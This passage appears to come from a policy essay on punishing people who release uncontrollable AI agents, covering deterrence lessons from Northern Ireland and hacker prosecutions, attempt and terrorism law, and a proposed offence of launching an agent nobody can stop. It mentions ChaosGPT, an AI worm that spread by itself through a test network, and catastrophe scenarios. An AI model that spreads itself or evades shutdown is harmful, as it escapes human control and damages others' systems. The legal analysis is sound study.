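| Falls curfew (1970) | Sealed off and searched a Catholic district of Belfast | No clear change |
| Internment (from 1971) | Detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial | Rose |
| Operation Motorman (1972) | Sent in more than 30,000 troops | Fell |
| Criminalisation and "Ulsterisation" (mid-1970s) | Treated jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and made local police responsible for security | Rose |
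| Loughgall (1987) | Killed eight members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) who were attacking a police station | No clear change |
| Gibraltar (1988) | Killed three IRA members who turned out to be unarmed | Rose |

Soldiers shot and killed more people at Loughgall than in Gibraltar, but attacks increased only after Gibraltar, where the dead were unarmed. This suggests that whether supporters consider the state's action unfair matters more than how severe it is, though two incidents cannot establish that.

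Criminalisation is the measure that most resembles prosecuting someone who releases an AI agent, and it seems to have backfired. Republican prisoners refused to accept that they were ordinary criminals. Ten died on hunger strike in 1981, including Bobby Sands, whom voters had elected to Parliament during his strike. But the policy also gave more power to a police force that many Catholics distrusted, and an IRA truce collapsed around the same time. Either could explain some of the increase in attacks.

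Motorman's success may owe little to fear of punishment. The troops retook parts of Belfast and Derry that the IRA had practically controlled, which made attacks harder to organise. *A nasty victory*, a chapter on the British campaign, argues that force was important against the IRA and also describes how much public support the group had. People who release AI agents have no neighbourhoods to shelter them, so a crackdown on them would probably provoke much less anger.

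### What followed the arrests of political hackers

Political hackers more closely resemble people who release AI agents. *Hackers Gone Wild* (Pendergrass, 2012) describes how LulzSec, an offshoot of the hacker collective Anonymous, attacked companies and government agencies in 2011. LulzSec returned from a brief "retirement" that July, just as the FBI arrested 14 people suspected of working with Anonymous. Experts told Dark Reading that arrests were unlikely to stop such loosely connected groups soon.

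In March 2012 prosecutors revealed that LulzSec's leader, known as Sabu, had been helping the FBI for months, and announced charges against other members. Austin Berglas, an FBI official, told HuffPost in 2013 that the arrests had a "huge deterrent effect" on Anonymous by making its members distrust each other. The FBI had an interest in this conclusion, and other experts told Softpedia (2013) that the movement could come back at any time.

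The Washington Times (2019) reported that IBM counted 35 significant attacks claimed by political hackers in 2015 and two in 2018. IBM analyst Camille Singleton suggested prosecutions and a drop in attacks under the Anonymous name as possible reasons for the decline. Engadget's *Activist hacking declined 95 percent since 2015* mentions at least 62 arrests since 2011 in the United States, Britain and Turkey, but also quarrels within Anonymous over impostors.

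It is hard to credit the LulzSec arrests with the decline, because they came three or four years before the high count of 2015. IBM also counted only incidents for which a particular group claimed responsibility (Singleton, 2019), so the count would fall if nervous hackers stopped claiming their attacks, even if they attacked just as often. IBM warned that the decline might be a lull, and the pro-Russian group NoName057 has since shown that political attacks can return.

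The most lasting effect of such arrests is probably distrust, because a group cannot function if any member might be an informant. Someone acting alone to release an AI agent does not have this problem, and the agent can do much of the work that hackers used to need accomplices for.

Prison can change a hacker's methods more than his principles, as it seems to have done with Jeremy Hammond. He was sentenced to ten years in 2013 for hacking the intelligence firm Stratfor. He told the judge that he still believed in political hacking but that it was time for him to seek change by other means. In 2019 he accepted extra time in custody rather than testify before a grand jury.

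### Whether punishment creates martyrs

The results from Northern Ireland give some support to the fear that punishment creates martyrs. Gary LaFree, who co-wrote the study, told Insurance Journal (2006) that deterrence alone "hasn't worked very well in practice" and that authorities should take more account of backlash. He also said that only seven of about 20,000 studies of terrorism since 2001 had tested whether government strategies worked. Later evidence is not much clearer. Carson (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the War on Terror*, reports that earlier statistical research on American killings of terrorists found mixed results.

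Prosecution under hacking law made a martyr of the programmer Aaron Swartz. American prosecutors charged him under the CFAA after he downloaded millions of academic articles, and he killed himself in January 2013 while awaiting trial. Later that month, Anonymous took over the US Sentencing Commission's website in protest. Many people who had no sympathy for hackers also thought the charges were excessive.

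Punishment can make a provocateur a martyr only if some people think it is unjust. An artist sentenced to ten years for releasing an agent that hurt nobody might have many admirers, particularly among people who already think software should be free of human owners, but someone whose agent shut down a hospital would have few.

That is a good reason for moderate sentences and ordinary charges, but a weaker reason not to prosecute. If successful stunts inspire imitators, as successful hijackings did, ignoring a harmful release would also encourage more releases. Harsher sentences add little deterrence anyway, so prosecutors would lose little by seeking shorter ones.

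### Removing the ability to act

If threats fail, the authorities can still use incapacitation. Prison incapacitates even someone who is happy to be there. Suppose the man would release an agent like his first one every year. A five-year sentence would prevent up to five more releases and $10 million of damage.

Incapacitation works poorly against drug dealing, because another dealer soon takes over the customers. It should work better against a lone ideologue, who has no customers to take over. But police would also have to seize the servers and money used by any AI agent he had already released.

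Courts can restrict an offender after prison. The American hacker Kevin Mitnick could not use the internet without permission for three years after his release in 2000. Such bans are harder to justify now that people need the internet to find work or rent a flat. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Courts would be more likely to uphold a narrower order that forbids someone to run AI agents or rent servers without supervision.

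All this comes after a conviction. To stop the first release, police need a reason to arrest somebody before his agent has done anything.

### Offences complete before any harm

People who welcome the harm may be the easiest to convict, though they are the hardest to deter. The gap in American hacking law protects people who are merely reckless about a break-in. Someone who tells his agent to wreck computers intends the damage, so offence (A) covers him. Attempts are also punishable under § 1030(b).

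Under the *Model Penal Code*, an attempt requires the intent to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it that strongly confirms that intent. Renting servers and loading them with an agent told to destroy files would probably qualify, so police could arrest someone at that stage without waiting for a launch. But because attempt generally requires a purpose to commit the crime, it would not cover a careless experimenter who had rented the same servers.

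A provocateur will say he was joking. The code also lets a judge reduce or dismiss a charge if the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the act nor the person endangered the public. ChaosGPT in 2023 fits that description almost perfectly. This defense weakens as agents improve, because the same instructions are more dangerous when given to a more capable agent.

Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 applies even earlier. It covers any conduct in preparation for terrorism, with a maximum sentence of life. British law counts serious disruption of an electronic system as terrorism if the person aims both to influence a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An ideologue could meet that definition, but a provocateur who only wanted to be famous would not.

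Other offences require no wish for harm. Drunk drivers are guilty even if they get home safely. Under the *Model Penal Code*, anyone who recklessly puts another person in danger of death or serious injury commits a misdemeanour, even if nobody gets hurt. That might cover releasing an agent where it could reach hospital systems, but not releasing one likely to damage only business files.

### An offence of release

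Legislators could fill the remaining gap by making it a crime to launch an agent that can act on other people's systems if the releaser knows that nobody can reliably stop it. The offence would be complete at launch. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the releaser hoped would happen, so it would not matter whether he was joking. The definition would need refining for some cases.

| Case | Could the agent act on other people's systems? | Did the person know nobody could reliably stop it? | Guilty? |
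|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT's user | Yes | No, the user could close the program | No |
| MJ Rathbun's operator | Yes | No, the operator could switch it off | No |
| OpenAI's test in July 2026 | Yes, but the company thought it had isolated the agents | No | No |
| The man in the example | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the moment of launch |
| An artist whose unstoppable agent only posts poems | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the law exempts it |

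Vagueness is the first legal difficulty. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to be clear enough that ordinary people can understand what they forbid, and to limit arbitrary enforcement. The phrase "reliably stop" could fail that test because it leaves unclear whose ability to stop the agent counts. If a host's ability to unplug the server counts, hardly anyone who rents a server would be guilty. If only the launcher's own off switch counts, a programmer who hands the controls to a colleague before going on holiday would be guilty.

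A more tightly worded law could require the launcher, or someone who has agreed to take responsibility, to have a tested way of stopping every copy within 24 hours. The knowledge requirement would also help, because the Supreme Court has said that such requirements can make a law less vague.

Free speech protections are only a limited obstacle to punishing people who release harmful agents to make a statement. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court held that the government may restrict conduct that carries a message if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing that message and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Preventing agents from damaging strangers' computers is such an interest, whether the person who releases them is an artist, an ideologue or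 someone who wants money.

A law that punished people for publishing agent code or arguing that AI should be free would be much harder to defend in court. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Wen's manifesto does not come close to meeting that test. The poet's agent is the hardest case because it only speaks. Legislators could exempt agents that cannot run code on other people's machines, move money or open accounts, though anyone can be sure an agent lacks these abilities only if it is quite limited.

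A careless definition of the offence could criminalise researchers who need to study dangerous agents. CleverHans, a security research site, describes an experiment in which an AI worm spread by itself through a test network for seven days, exploiting flaws and copying itself onto each machine it took over. The proposed offence would not cover this experiment, because the worm could not act on outsiders' systems. If it escaped through an unknown flaw, the researchers would still not have released it knowingly.

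A general exemption for research would be a mistake, since provocateurs also call their projects experiments. Liability should depend on how well someone contained the agent, regardless of what they called the project. Legislators could reduce the chilling effect on lawful research by publishing a list of precautions that guarantee immunity.

Such an offence would probably not deter the man who values the harm at $600,000, but it could help police stop him. If police caught one in ten such people before launch, and each would have done $2 million of damage, they would prevent an average of $200,000 of damage per planned release, even if the offence deterred nobody.

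### People who help

Someone who helps with an ordinary crime is generally guilty only if they meant the crime to succeed, which makes most suppliers hard to prosecute. American law is stricter when the crime is on a list of offences linked to terrorism. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2339A, a person commits a crime by providing money, equipment or services while merely knowing that someone will use them for a listed offence. The list includes intentional computer damage that affects ten or more protected computers. The maximum sentence is normally 15 years.

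A friend who lent the man a server, knowing that he wanted to wreck 400 computers, could therefore be guilty even if he disapproved of the plan. The threat of prosecution might deter the friend, since he has much less to gain than the man. A host that knew nothing of the plan would not be guilty, nor would anyone who helped a merely reckless releaser, because the damage must be intentional.

If prosecutors interpreted "knowledge" too broadly, the same law could deter people who might help only by accident, or discourage people from working on agents at all. Prosecutors should have to prove that a developer knew a particular customer was about to misuse his code, not just that some users would.

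### When no court would remain

Punishment is possible only if police, courts and prisons still exist after the harm. If an agent destroyed humanity, as ChaosGPT's user asked it to, nobody would be left to hold a trial. A smaller catastrophe could also prevent prosecution by destroying the records and institutions it requires. Damages and insurance would fail in these cases too.

A law that punishes only actual harm can fail to deter even someone who doesn't want a catastrophe. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a collapse that no court survives, and otherwise does no harm. The person who releases it will never be punished, because either it does no harm or no court is left to punish him. His expected penalty is zero, so a $20,000 gain is enough reason for him to release it.

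An offence complete at launch would change that, because he could go to prison in the 99 cases out of 100 where the launch does no harm. If the authorities caught 5% of releasers whenever the courts survived, his expected penalty would be $24,750 (0.99 × 0.05 × $500,000), more than he stands to gain.

Under the same law, someone who hopes for the catastrophe would face prison if his agent failed and no punishment if it succeeded, which would give him a reason to build a more destructive one. The authorities would have to find him before he released the agent, or stop it while they still could.
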